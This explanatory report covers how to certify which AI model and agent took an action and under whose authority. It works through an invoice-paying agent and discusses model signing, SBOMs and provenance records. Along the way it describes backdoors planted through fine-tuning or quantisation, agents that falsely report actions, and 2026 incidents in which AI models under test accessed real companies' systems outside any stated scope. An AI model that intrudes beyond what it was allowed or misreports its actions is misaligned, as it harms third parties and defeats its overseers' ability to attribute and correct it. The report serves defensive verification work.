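# Certifying which AI model and agent produced an action, and under whose authority

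## What has to be certified when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tools, such as sending a message, changing a database, deploying code or approving a payment. People outside the firm that runs the agent see only the result. To rely on that result or dispute it later, they need to know which model was used, where it came from, what instructions and tools it had, and who had allowed it to act. Certifying an action means recording those facts, signing the record and giving others a way to check it. Software firms have long done something similar for their own products, with signed releases and lists of components (software bills of materials), and many of the same methods apply to agents. Agents are harder to certify because their behaviour comes from a model that several parties may have altered in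 turn, and because their authority to act comes from someone else.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four things whose identity may need to be established: the model (the trained artifact), the agent (a configured deployment with its prompt and tools), the workload (one process running on one machine) and the delegation (what a person or organisation has authorised). They reviewed about 80 sources, from standards to vendors' papers, and found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity.

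### A payment of 48,000 euros

Suppose a firm wants an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers learned in training). The firm fine-tunes the model on its past invoices, quantises it to make it cheaper to run, and hires an outside provider to serve it. A manager delegates to the agent the power to approve invoices of up to 50,000 euros. An invoice for 48,000 euros arrives, the agent approves it, and the firm's bank pays the supplier.

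Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one job. Training adjusts the weights until the model does better on those examples, so the firm ends up with a derived model whose weights differ from those of the base model. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang (2026) describes fine-tuning as the main way to adapt large networks and warns that a party can claim a small update while inserting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) or overwriting large parts of the model.

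Quantising a model stores each weight with fewer bits. A weight that took 16 bits may take 4, which leaves only 16 possible values, and the program rounds each weight to the nearest one. If those values are 0.05 apart, 0.23 becomes 0.25. The file shrinks to about a quarter of its size and the model answers almost as before, but the small difference can matter. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers made models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7 per cent. Merging two models, or pruning one by deleting weights that contribute little, also produces a derived model.

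### Hashes, signatures and logs

Engineers use a cryptographic hash to refer to one exact file among all these versions. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit of the file gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The firm's base model, fine-tuned model and quantised model therefore have three different hashes. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not who made them. If the hashes differ, comparing them does not show how closely the two models are related.

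A valid digital signature shows that someone who held a particular private key signed exactly this text. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the hash of the text, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature is valid. The text may still be false, and a thief who has the key can sign as well as its owner can. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that neither signatures nor logs can prove in advance that an agent's action will be correct or will comply with a policy.

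A public key is a number, so a verifier (the party that checks a statement and decides whether to rely on it) has to find out whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular party. The certificate's issuer also has a key that needs a certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain up to a root key that the verifier already trusts. Sharif proposes such a hierarchy for AI providers, with a root key that lasts for years, model-signing keys that last for months, and keys for single deployments that last for days or weeks. An attacker who steals the root key can forge everything below it.

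An attestation is a signed claim about how something came to exist or about what is running. A build server can sign a claim that it produced a file from particular source code and settings, which engineers call build provenance. Trusted hardware, meaning a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, can sign a measurement of the program it has loaded. An attestation's value depends on what its signer could observe. For example, a firm that signs a claim about its provider's servers is mostly repeating what the provider told it.

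A transparency log is a shared list that people can add to but nobody can secretly change. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the usual construction, a Merkle tree, to agents' activity. The software hashes each event, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. To show that an event is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes a verifier needs to recompute the root, about 20 for a log of a million entries. If the operator later alters an old entry, the log no longer matches the roots other people have kept, but this check cannot detect an entry that was false when it was added.

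### Seven claims in one sentence

Someone at a firm who says "our agent approved the invoice" is making at least seven claims. A full record of the payment needs an entry for each claim, and the firm has none so far.

| Field | Claim that the entry has to support | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | These are the exact weights. | (empty) |
| Lineage | They derive from the named base model. | (empty) |
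| Execution | This model produced the output. | (empty) |
| Configuration | This prompt, these tools and this software were in force. | (empty) |
| Effect | The output led to this payment. | (empty) |
| Authority | Someone had authorised the payment. | (empty) |
| Standing | Nobody has since revoked the model, the keys or the authority. | (empty) |

Each of these claims can be true while the next one down is false. People conflate them because they tend to be true together in ordinary business.

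The firm hashes the model file it downloaded, and the hash matches the one the publisher posted, so it has the right weights. The model's stated history may still be false. The network-equipment maker Cisco warns that a model card, the descriptive page published with a model, can present a modified copy of another model as trained from scratch. The firm would then be unable to tell which known weaknesses or licence terms its model had inherited. Cisco also argues that who operates and updates a model is a separate question from what its weights carry over from earlier models, so knowing the publisher does not establish the model's history.

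Even a fully accurate lineage from the firm cannot show which model the provider is running. The firm has documented the base model, the fine-tuning and the quantising, but the provider runs the servers and could load a cheaper model while billing for the agreed one. Sharif lists this silent substitution among the threats to be met. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) defines separate adversary roles for the developer, the deployer, the user and whoever fine-tunes the model, and it includes a false statement about which model is running among the deployer's possible attacks. In the payment example, the firm did the fine-tuning and the provider is the deployer.

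The right model may run under the wrong configuration. For example, an administrator might edit the agent's standing instructions and remove the step that compares the supplier's bank details with the firm's files. The model's weights would be unchanged, so it would still pass every check. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, where attackers can inject text into a prompt, steal credentials or abuse access to tools without changing the model.

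Even when the model and configuration are correct, what the agent wrote can differ from what happened. The agent may report an approval that it never sent, or its software may send the bank a different account number from the one in the approval. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this with two records. The agent writes its own account, while three interceptors outside its control capture the tool calls, shell commands and file changes. A separate process, not the agent, then compares the two records and computes a fidelity score. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a recorder captures the calls that the agent issues, with their arguments, and a gate ties any human approval to the arguments that the reviewer saw, so an approval for one bank account would not be valid for another.

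A payment can also be correct and fully traceable but still lack authority, for example if the manager may approve office supplies but the invoice is for machinery. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, built a software layer that records which authority and which facts each decision depends on, and compared workflows with and without it. Both often reached the same outcomes, but only the governed workflows consistently kept the evidence for them and kept tasks open when claims of completion were unsupported. Checking outcomes alone would have missed this difference. The layer performed less well on synthetic case files from outside the setting its rules were written for, blocking far too many of them.

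Authority can also lapse. *AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot with a signed instruction to collect a trolley from bay 7. If someone moves the trolley to bay 4, the signature remains valid because the instruction is genuine and unaltered, but the robot should no longer carry it out. McPhillips therefore wants verifiers to report two results, one for the signature and one for whether the action is still admissible. Similarly, in the payment example, if the manager withdraws the delegation at noon and the agent approves the invoice at three, software that checks only the signature on the delegation will accept the approval.

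Even seven good entries would not establish whether the firm owed the money. The right model with the right prompt can approve a skilfully forged invoice under valid authority.

### Lineage certificate, legitimacy reference and action record

The weights and lineage fields describe the model, so one document can serve thousands of payments made with that model. This document, called a lineage certificate in this report, is a signed statement that identifies the model and lists the models it came from, as well as the data and training steps where known. The authority field needs a legitimacy reference, which is a checkable pointer from an action to the delegation, approval or policy that authorised it. An action record is a signed entry that links one action to a model, an agent, a legitimacy reference and a time.

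No published standard appears to use the term "lineage certificate" or "legitimacy reference". Sharif's proposed "attestation chain" comes close to a lineage certificate. It is a series of signed statements that runs from the training data through the weights, the quantised version and the deployment to each output. Each statement contains the hash of the previous one, so a verifier can trace an output back to the training data. Sharif published the proposal as an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. Such drafts lapse after at most six months, and this one expired in October 2026. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a near equivalent called "Content Credentials". C2PA's specification uses these to attach tamper-evident information to media files,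 and the guidance extends them to models, training datasets and outputs. Mithril Security offers a tool that issues a "certificate" of how a model was trained, but it is a product, not a standard.

*Context Lineage Assurance* uses "lineage" to mean a log of what agents did, while *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses it to mean a model's ancestry. In the second paper, "attesting" means comparing the parameters of a supposed parent and child to test whether one descends from the other, and it involves no signature. The test can therefore contradict a signed certificate, so a verifier who doubts the certificate's issuer can use it as a check.

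The only close match for "legitimacy reference" is the legitimacyRef field in McPhillips's proposal, which is also an individual Internet-Draft and expires in March 2027. The field has a narrower meaning, because it points to a versioned statement of whether an authority is currently admissible, whereas a legitimacy reference as defined above points to the grant itself and leaves its current standing to a separate check. The proposal also includes a "public action record", which a verifier can use to check a signature without seeing any secret keys.

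*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "decision–action lineage", which is similar to the action record but fuller. It covers the sources, model, memory, permission, tool and approver behind an action, as well as the resulting change. It also has a field for where each instruction came from. In the book's running example, several agents pass a task along, and at the third handover a reviewer can see from that field that the instruction originated in a retrieved document, without reading three agents' transcripts. Recording the origin of instructions is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, because invoices are documents from strangers.

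### Who asks, and whose records answer

Before they act, the supplier and the bank must decide whether the agent's approval binds the firm. An auditor asks months later whether the agent respected the 50,000-euro limit, on this invoice and on all the others. A court may have to divide a loss between the firm, the provider and the model's developer. Each has an interest in blaming the others, so a record that one of them wrote and could have altered will not carry much weight. Incident responders, who have the least time, need to know which keys to withdraw and which other systems run the same model. Shared credentials make their work harder. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6 per cent of organisations run their agents on shared access keys, which can make it impossible to tell one agent from another even in the firm's own logs.

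Several companies faced the question of attribution in 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began its own review after OpenAI's disclosure, and Meta followed (Fortune, 2026). Reuters reported Meta's confirmation in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Sinkewicz (2026) reported Google's case in *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*.

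Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, could tell that an autonomous agent system had broken into it, but did not know which model powered the system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events, from which staff reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the intruder had touched. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported after its own investigation that a combination of its models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to The Decoder, at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible, and Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. OpenAI had been testing the models with a reduced tendency to refuse cyber tasks, so the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" does not fully describe what acted,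 since customers used that model in a different configuration.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed its own transcripts of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing, so without the transcripts there might have been no known incidents to attribute. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that the first search had missed. Staff found it while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The fourth incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved before training had finished. The checkpoint has the same name as the released model but different weights,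 so a hash of the weights in the record would have distinguished the two.

The authority field would also have been hard to fill in. Anthropic had authorised the tests, but none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. A verifier who followed a pointer to that authorisation still could not have determined whether the model was allowed to access a given machine.

Other cases fit the pattern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model. Google's incidents took place in May, and the company confirmed them only in September, according to an account that Willison (2026) quotes. In all these cases, a party that had built or run the model searched its files and chose to publish, and that is how outsiders learned which developer's model had acted. The bank in the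 payment example is in the same position as Hugging Face was in July. It can log every instruction it receives, but only the provider's machines have recorded which model produced the instruction.

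## Listing the parts of software and of AI systems

The firm in the payment example cannot see inside its provider's machines, but it can list what it handed over: the model file, the models that file was derived from, the agent's code and the libraries the code needs. Software makers keep similar lists for their products, called software bills of materials (SBOMs). A lineage certificate can use much of the same format, but it would have some of the same weaknesses.

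An SBOM is a nested inventory of a product's components and any components they contain. It gives each one's name, version and place in the nesting. For example, an accounting program might use a library that reads PDF files, and that library might use another to unpack images. The program's makers may never have heard of the image library, but a flaw in it can be a flaw in their product. Engineers call the image library a transitive dependency of the program.

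Finding such flaws is the main use of SBOMs. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, lists 18 papers on managing vulnerabilities and seven on the next most common use, transparency. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in versions 2.0 to 2.4 of the image library, and a public database records the library and the affected versions. A scanner compares every line of the SBOM with the database and reports that the accounting program contains version 2.3. A company with SBOMs for all its software can search them together to learn which systems to patch, without waiting to hear from each supplier. If a product contains the flawed library but is not affected, its supplier can say so in an advisory, for instance in the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) format.

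### The minimum fields, 2021 and 2026

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set the first minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM) in 2021. It had seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the SBOM data, and timestamp. It required only top-level dependencies, because the tools available then could handle little more.

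In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 other agencies, from 14 countries in all, replaced that list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 fields, ten of them new. Three of the new fields give a component's licence, its hash and the algorithm that produced the hash.

The other seven new fields describe the SBOM itself. They give its version, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that made it, its author's signature and its "generation context". The generation context states whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program. An SBOM made from source code can differ from one made from the finished program. The signature does not guarantee that the contents are true, and CISA's minimum elements do not cover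 their accuracy or completeness.

CISA also tightened the rule on gaps. When a field has no value, the author should state whether the information is unknown to the author or deliberately withheld. The 2021 version grouped both as "known unknowns". The distinction matters because the list must now cover all components, including transitive dependencies, so that a recipient can conclude that a newly reported flaw in an unlisted component does no harm. Recipients can't conclude this if the list has unmarked gaps.

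The minimum applies to AI software but contains no fields specific to it, and its definition of a dependency fits models poorly. CISA defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component is necessary for the operation of another. The accounting program cannot read PDFs without its library, but the firm's quantised model would still run if the firm deleted the base model's file. The closest provision is a footnote on copied code, which CISA asks authors to record as a local fork that the product depends on.

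### The G7 elements for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". The 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, are voluntary and supplement the general minimum elements for an SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: author, signature, tool, date, relationships between components |
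| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system: components, data flows, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Each model: name, version, producer, hash, description, training, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset: content, origin, sensitivity, hash, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, links to known flaws |
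| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operating figures such as uptime |

A model's ancestry goes in the "Model description" element, alongside its capabilities and known limitations, rather than in a separate element. The group's examples for this description include the predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The group sets no format for the description, so one supplier could give a name and version while another writes "based on a leading open model". A program searching for every descendant of a flawed base model would probably miss the second supplier's model.

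An author can also record a model's ancestry in the dependency relationship, which the group defines more broadly than CISA does. The group's definition covers a component that is "largely derived from" another. The group had forked software in mind and does not define "largely". A quantised copy of a model surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a merger of four models is largely derived from any of them, or whether a distilled model is largely derived from its teacher when it contains none of the teacher's weights.

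The G7 elements allow several producers for one model, including companies that only fine-tuned it, whereas CISA wants a single producer for each component. Under the G7 elements, the payment model's listed producers would be both the base model's publisher and the firm.

The group considered adding an element for the system's level of autonomy, to help readers judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It decided against a separate element, noting that jurisdictions might deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements. There is also no separate element for an agent's standing instructions. The payment agent's inventory could therefore look the same whether the agent drafts approvals for a manager to sign or approves 48,000 euros by itself.

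### How CycloneDX and SPDX name a parent

Two data formats dominate, CycloneDX and SPDX, and they record parentage differently. CycloneDX puts the parent inside the child's entry, in a section called "pedigree" that lists ancestors. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a made-up example, a text-to-speech model whose ancestor is version 0.9.0 of a phoneme model. The entry links to the ancestor's model card and to a record of how it was made. The training data is a separate component that the child's entry refers to. The format has a field for hashes, but the example gives no hash for the ancestor, so a reader could not tell exactly which file the parent's name refers to.

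A pedigree can also list descendants and patches. According to the documentation of erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, a code module for the format, a pedigree can include variants whose exact relation to the component may not be known. A variant entry would suit a model that resembles another for undocumented reasons.

SPDX gives each model its own element, an "AIPackage", and joins elements with labelled links. Version 3.0.1 has the links "trainedOn" and "testedOn" for datasets and "descendantOf" for parentage. An earlier version of SPDX defined "descendantOf" as having the same lineage and a later date, and gave a modified file as the example. Neither this link nor an entry in CycloneDX's ancestor list records whether the child came from fine-tuning, merging or quantising, so that detail has to go into notes or build provenance.

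Converting between systems can lose the link to a parent model. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide to filling in SPDX from Hugging Face's model cards, maps the card's "finetuned_from" entry to a field called "informationAboutTraining", which is meant to describe the training steps. A program that follows links cannot find the parent from that field, although a person reading it can.

### How accurate the lists are

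SBOM generators often produce different lists for the same software, partly because no one has specified exactly what they should include. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with the projects' lockfiles, in which a package manager records the exact version of everything it installs.

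| Tool | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The JavaScript scores are low mainly because Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, which programmers need to build and test a program but which the finished program does not use. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages, but it listed both kinds in projects that used a different package manager. The standards specify how to describe a component but not which components to include, so Prado and colleagues argue that better code alone cannot remove such differences in scope.

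Some of the differences were errors. cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples", and it listed a component called "for@license" that it had taken from a comment in the source code. Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs when there was no lockfile. A recipient who followed CISA's reasoning about absent components would take an empty SBOM to mean that no known flaw applied.

Other gaps come from missing data in the projects themselves. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools on real projects with known contents, and the tools found fewer than 58.5 per cent of the dependencies. The paper attributes this to inconsistent and incomplete metadata. Software installed by hand is especially easy to miss. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, the packaged environments in which much server software runs. Half of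 them contained packages installed by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30 and 70 per cent of those installations.

The tools also leave required fields blank. None of the three that Prado and colleagues tested ever filled in the supplier, which the minimum had required since 2021. Only cdxgen provided hashes and the generation context.

Even an accurate list of a program's parts can lead to false security warnings. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, studied 2,414 open-source projects and found that SBOMs made from lockfiles were accurate and consistent. They then ran vulnerability scanners on these SBOMs and checked a set of the warnings by hand. They found that 92 per cent were false alarms, mostly because the program contained a flawed library but never ran the flawed part of it. Tracing which functions each program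 called removed 61.9 per cent of the false alarms.

AI bills of materials are even less complete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated a bill for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool from OWASP, a security non-profit. The tool also scores completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Every bill had the basic structure the format requires, but only 39.35 per cent named a dataset and 16.74 per cent gave technical limitations. Almost all had something in the description field, yet only 211 (0.22 per cent) had a meaningful description rather than a placeholder.

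Some fields, including intended use and level of autonomy, were empty in the bills for all 97,940 models. This suggests that the generator never fills those fields, whatever the publishers wrote, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect their results. None of the fields they counted was specifically for a parent model, so a bill could get the top score without recording any ancestry.

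Better generators would recover some of the missing information, but they cannot supply what the publisher never wrote down. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites work by D'Avino and colleagues, who attributed 99.18 per cent of the missing fields in their own AI bills to information that was absent from the model card or in a part of the card their tool did not read. It also points out that the information may be in documents the card links to, such as a technical report, and that such tools do not open these documents.

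### An inventory for the payment agent

The firm can now draw up its own list, and it helps to record how the firm knows each item. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that similarly marks each attribute of a running AI service as declared, inferred or unresolved.

| Part | Entry | How the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model delivered to the provider | Hash of the quantised file | Computed it |
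| Its parent | Hash of the fine-tuned model | Made it |
| Base model | Name, version and hash | Matched the file to the publisher's hash |
| Base model's ancestors | None: "trained from scratch" | Publisher's claim |
| Base model's training data | Unknown | Publisher has not disclosed it |
| Fine-tuning data | Hash of the invoice set; contents withheld | Own files |
| Agent's code and libraries | SBOM made from the lockfile | Own build |
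| Serving software and hardware | Names and versions | Provider's statement |
| Instructions and tools | Hash of the prompt and the tool list | Own files |

The two gaps in the data differ in kind. The firm withholds its invoices because they contain its suppliers' bank details, but it could show them to an auditor. It does not know what data the base model was trained on, so no audit of the firm would uncover this. The base model's publisher does know, so it would have to mark the same item as withheld in its own SBOM. If the firm links to that SBOM instead of copying from it, an auditor can see whom to ask.

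The firm also relies on others for information about the base model's ancestry and the provider's software. If the publisher's claim about that ancestry is false, the firm will repeat it in good faith, and everyone who builds on the firm's model will copy it.

With this inventory, the firm can fill in the weights and lineage fields of the payment record and draft the configuration field. These three entries are still unsigned, and the other four fields are empty.

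### Produced but seldom used

Critics object that companies produce SBOMs but almost nobody uses them. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) provides the best evidence for this. It draws on interviews in 2022 and 2023 with 61 practitioners at nine companies with mature security teams. The interviewer scored each company on 73 security tasks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully in place), in steps of 0.25. Delivering SBOMs averaged 0.19 and using them averaged 0.03, which means that one company had begun trying to use them and the other eight had not.

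Open-source projects show a similar gap. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites a finding that only 46 per cent of projects using an SBOM generator published the SBOMs they generated, although adoption was rising. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) describes a survey in which 76 per cent of organisations were working on adopting SBOMs, but there were doubts about how customers would benefit.

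*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) accepts that customers often don't know what to do with the SBOMs they receive, but says that software developers have used SBOMs successfully in their own work. Its evidence, conversations at industry meetings, is weak but fits the interviews. The same nine companies scored 0.97 for automated security scanning, which many organisations use to check third-party components. They looked for flawed components with their own tools and ignored their suppliers' SBOMs. The interviews are several years old and predate both the 2026 minimum and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes SBOMs compulsory from December 2027.

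A company that buys an AI model has to rely on what the publisher declares about the training data, because it cannot recover a list of that data by scanning the weights file. The publisher's list therefore matters more than it does for ordinary software, where a buyer can scan the program and rebuild much of the parts list itself.

The low figures for use are still a warning to anyone designing a lineage certificate. No clerk at the bank will read one before paying an invoice, so the certificate can affect the payment only if the bank's software checks it automatically and has a rule for what to do when it is missing. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group similarly considers SBOMs for AI insufficient unless organisations connect them to scanners and security advisories.

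### From parts list to lineage certificate

Much of the SBOM's design suits a lineage certificate. The certificate can identify each model by its hash, link it to its parents, distinguish the statement's author from the model's maker, and mark what is unknown or withheld. CISA's rule that authors reissue an SBOM when they find an error or learn something new about a component would also help, because a model's true parentage may be discovered years after its release. A lineage certificate would need to record each derivation link in a fixed format that names the operation, instead of in a free-text description.

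Matching parts to known flaws carries over less well to AI systems. If someone finds a backdoor in the base model, the firm can search its certificates and list every model descended from it, but the list doesn't show whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning and quantisation. With ordinary software, engineers can often check whether a flaw affects a program by tracing whether the program calls the flawed function, as Zhou and colleagues did. A backdoor in a model is spread through the weights and has no function to trace, so the firm would have to test each derived model. Without such tests, the search could produce as many false alarms as the software scanners did.

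Koch argues that an inventory of components does not authorise anyone to use the assembled system and cannot show that the system meets a requirement.

A list of parts also doesn't show which of them ran. Even a tool such as kBs-aibom, which takes its inventory from a live service, would give the firm only the provider's account of what was on the machine at the time of the scan. CISA notes that hosted software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the operator. If the provider swapped in a cheaper model after delivery, the firm's inventory would still correctly describe the delivered file, but it wouldn't be evidence of which model approved the invoice.

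## Signing a model and the record of how it was made

The firm's inventory lists hashes of its model files, but anyone who can edit the inventory can replace a hash. If the firm signs the inventory, nobody without its private key can change an entry unnoticed. Signing also makes the firm answerable for what the inventory contains. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), relies on this accountability. It recommends that producers sign claims about a model, such as the hash of a file, the inputs used to make the model, or its score on a test. A recipient first decides whether to trust the signer and then checks the signature. If a claim later proves false, everyone can see who made it and trust that signer less.

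### Signing a folder of files

A language model usually arrives as a folder containing the weights (often split across several files), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing the whole folder at once. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes the format. Signing takes four steps.

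1. The signer's software hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same folder always gives the same list.
3. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file beside the model, with the certificate or other material that a verifier needs.

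The model's files don't change, so programs can load them as before. One signature over the whole list is also safer than one per file, because separate signatures would all still be valid if someone combined this month's weights with last month's configuration.

To verify the model, the recipient's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. A recipient who uses only part of the folder, such as one of several file formats, can check just those files. The recipient also has to specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the model, sign it with their own key and pass the check.

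In the payment example, the firm checked its base model against a hash on the publisher's web page. An intruder who controlled the page could have replaced both the file and the hash. With a signed manifest, the intruder would also need the publisher's key. The same applies to a model hub, a site that stores and distributes other people's models.

CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication, and a signature made at publication would cover the altered version. It advises recipients to verify the signature after downloading the model and again immediately before loading it into memory.

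### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A publisher can keep one signing key for years. This is simple and works without an outside service, but a thief who copies the key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name until someone notices and revokes the key.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a new one for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The training software first gets a token from an identity provider, using OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. The token names a person or an automated process. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties that identity to the new key just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public transparency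 log. The log entry lets a verifier check the signature years later, even though the certificate expired soon after signing.

With this method, the publisher doesn't have to guard a key for years, and it can watch the log for models that someone else, such as a rogue employee, has signed in its name. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) credits Sigstore with making key management much easier. But verifiers have to rely on the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log. They also need to know exactly which identity to expect, which may be one release process in one code repository rather than just a company's name. Anyone can read the public log, so a firm that wants to keep its model releases private would have to run its own copy of Sigstore or use an ordinary key, both of which OMS allows.

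Short-lived certificates do not prevent theft either. A thief who takes the token while it is valid can obtain a genuine certificate with it.

### Who signs models now

The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication, which is later than CoSAI recommends. One illustration shows the "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. NVIDIA made that signature, so it is evidence that NVIDIA published this copy, not that Meta produced these weights. NVIDIA's instructions have users download its public certificate from its own servers. A careful user would save the certificate and reuse it, so that a later intruder could not replace the certificate along with a model.

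Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, has instead tried signing each model itself when the author uploads it, using the author's account as the identity. Authors don't have to do anything new. But because the hub both vouches for the author's identity and requests the certificate, a compromised hub could sign in any author's name, although the log would keep a trace. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but it calls the work there an experiment and describes the features of a prototype.

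There seems to be no published count of OMS signatures across model hubs. The nearest measurement is old and covers signed commits instead. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, and its signature identifies who made the change. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face and found signed commits in 132 of them (0.21 per cent). Only two verified organisations had any repository with signed commits.

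Signing is more common in ordinary software, but *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion commits. Nearly all the signers used PGP, which relies on keys that people manage themselves. Only 0.02 per cent of the signed commits used Sigstore or the older X.509 certificates. Most developers who sign code therefore do not use the short-lived certificates that the model-signing projects recommend.

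### Recording how a model was made

An OMS signature identifies the files and their signer but does not record how the signer made them. Engineers record that with in-toto, a framework for signed claims about the steps of software production. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines three main parts of a statement. The subject lists the files the claim concerns, each with its hash. The predicate type is an address that identifies the kind of claim, so that a program can interpret it. The predicate holds the claim itself. Nobody can reuse the statement for a different file, because the hash would not match.

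SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies a predicate for build provenance and grades the systems that produce it. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the builder made the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
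| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

A package built at Level 3 can still contain badly written or malicious code. The level measures how hard it is to interfere with the build and its record.

Training a model resembles building software, but with more inputs. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes in-toto statements that cover the datasets and how the trainers sampled them, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of hardware, and the start and end of the run. A gate would check these statements before a model enters a company's systems, and would allow, quarantine or block the model. In one example, a model arrives without a signer's identity, in a format that can run code when a program loads it. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing so that a person can decide. Tan and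 colleagues have planned an evaluation of the gate but have not yet reported results.

*Sentry* (2025) describes two other projects that also adapt existing tools. Google's Model Transparency initiative applies Sigstore and SLSA to machine learning. Atlas is a framework that attests training pipelines and uses the C2PA standard.

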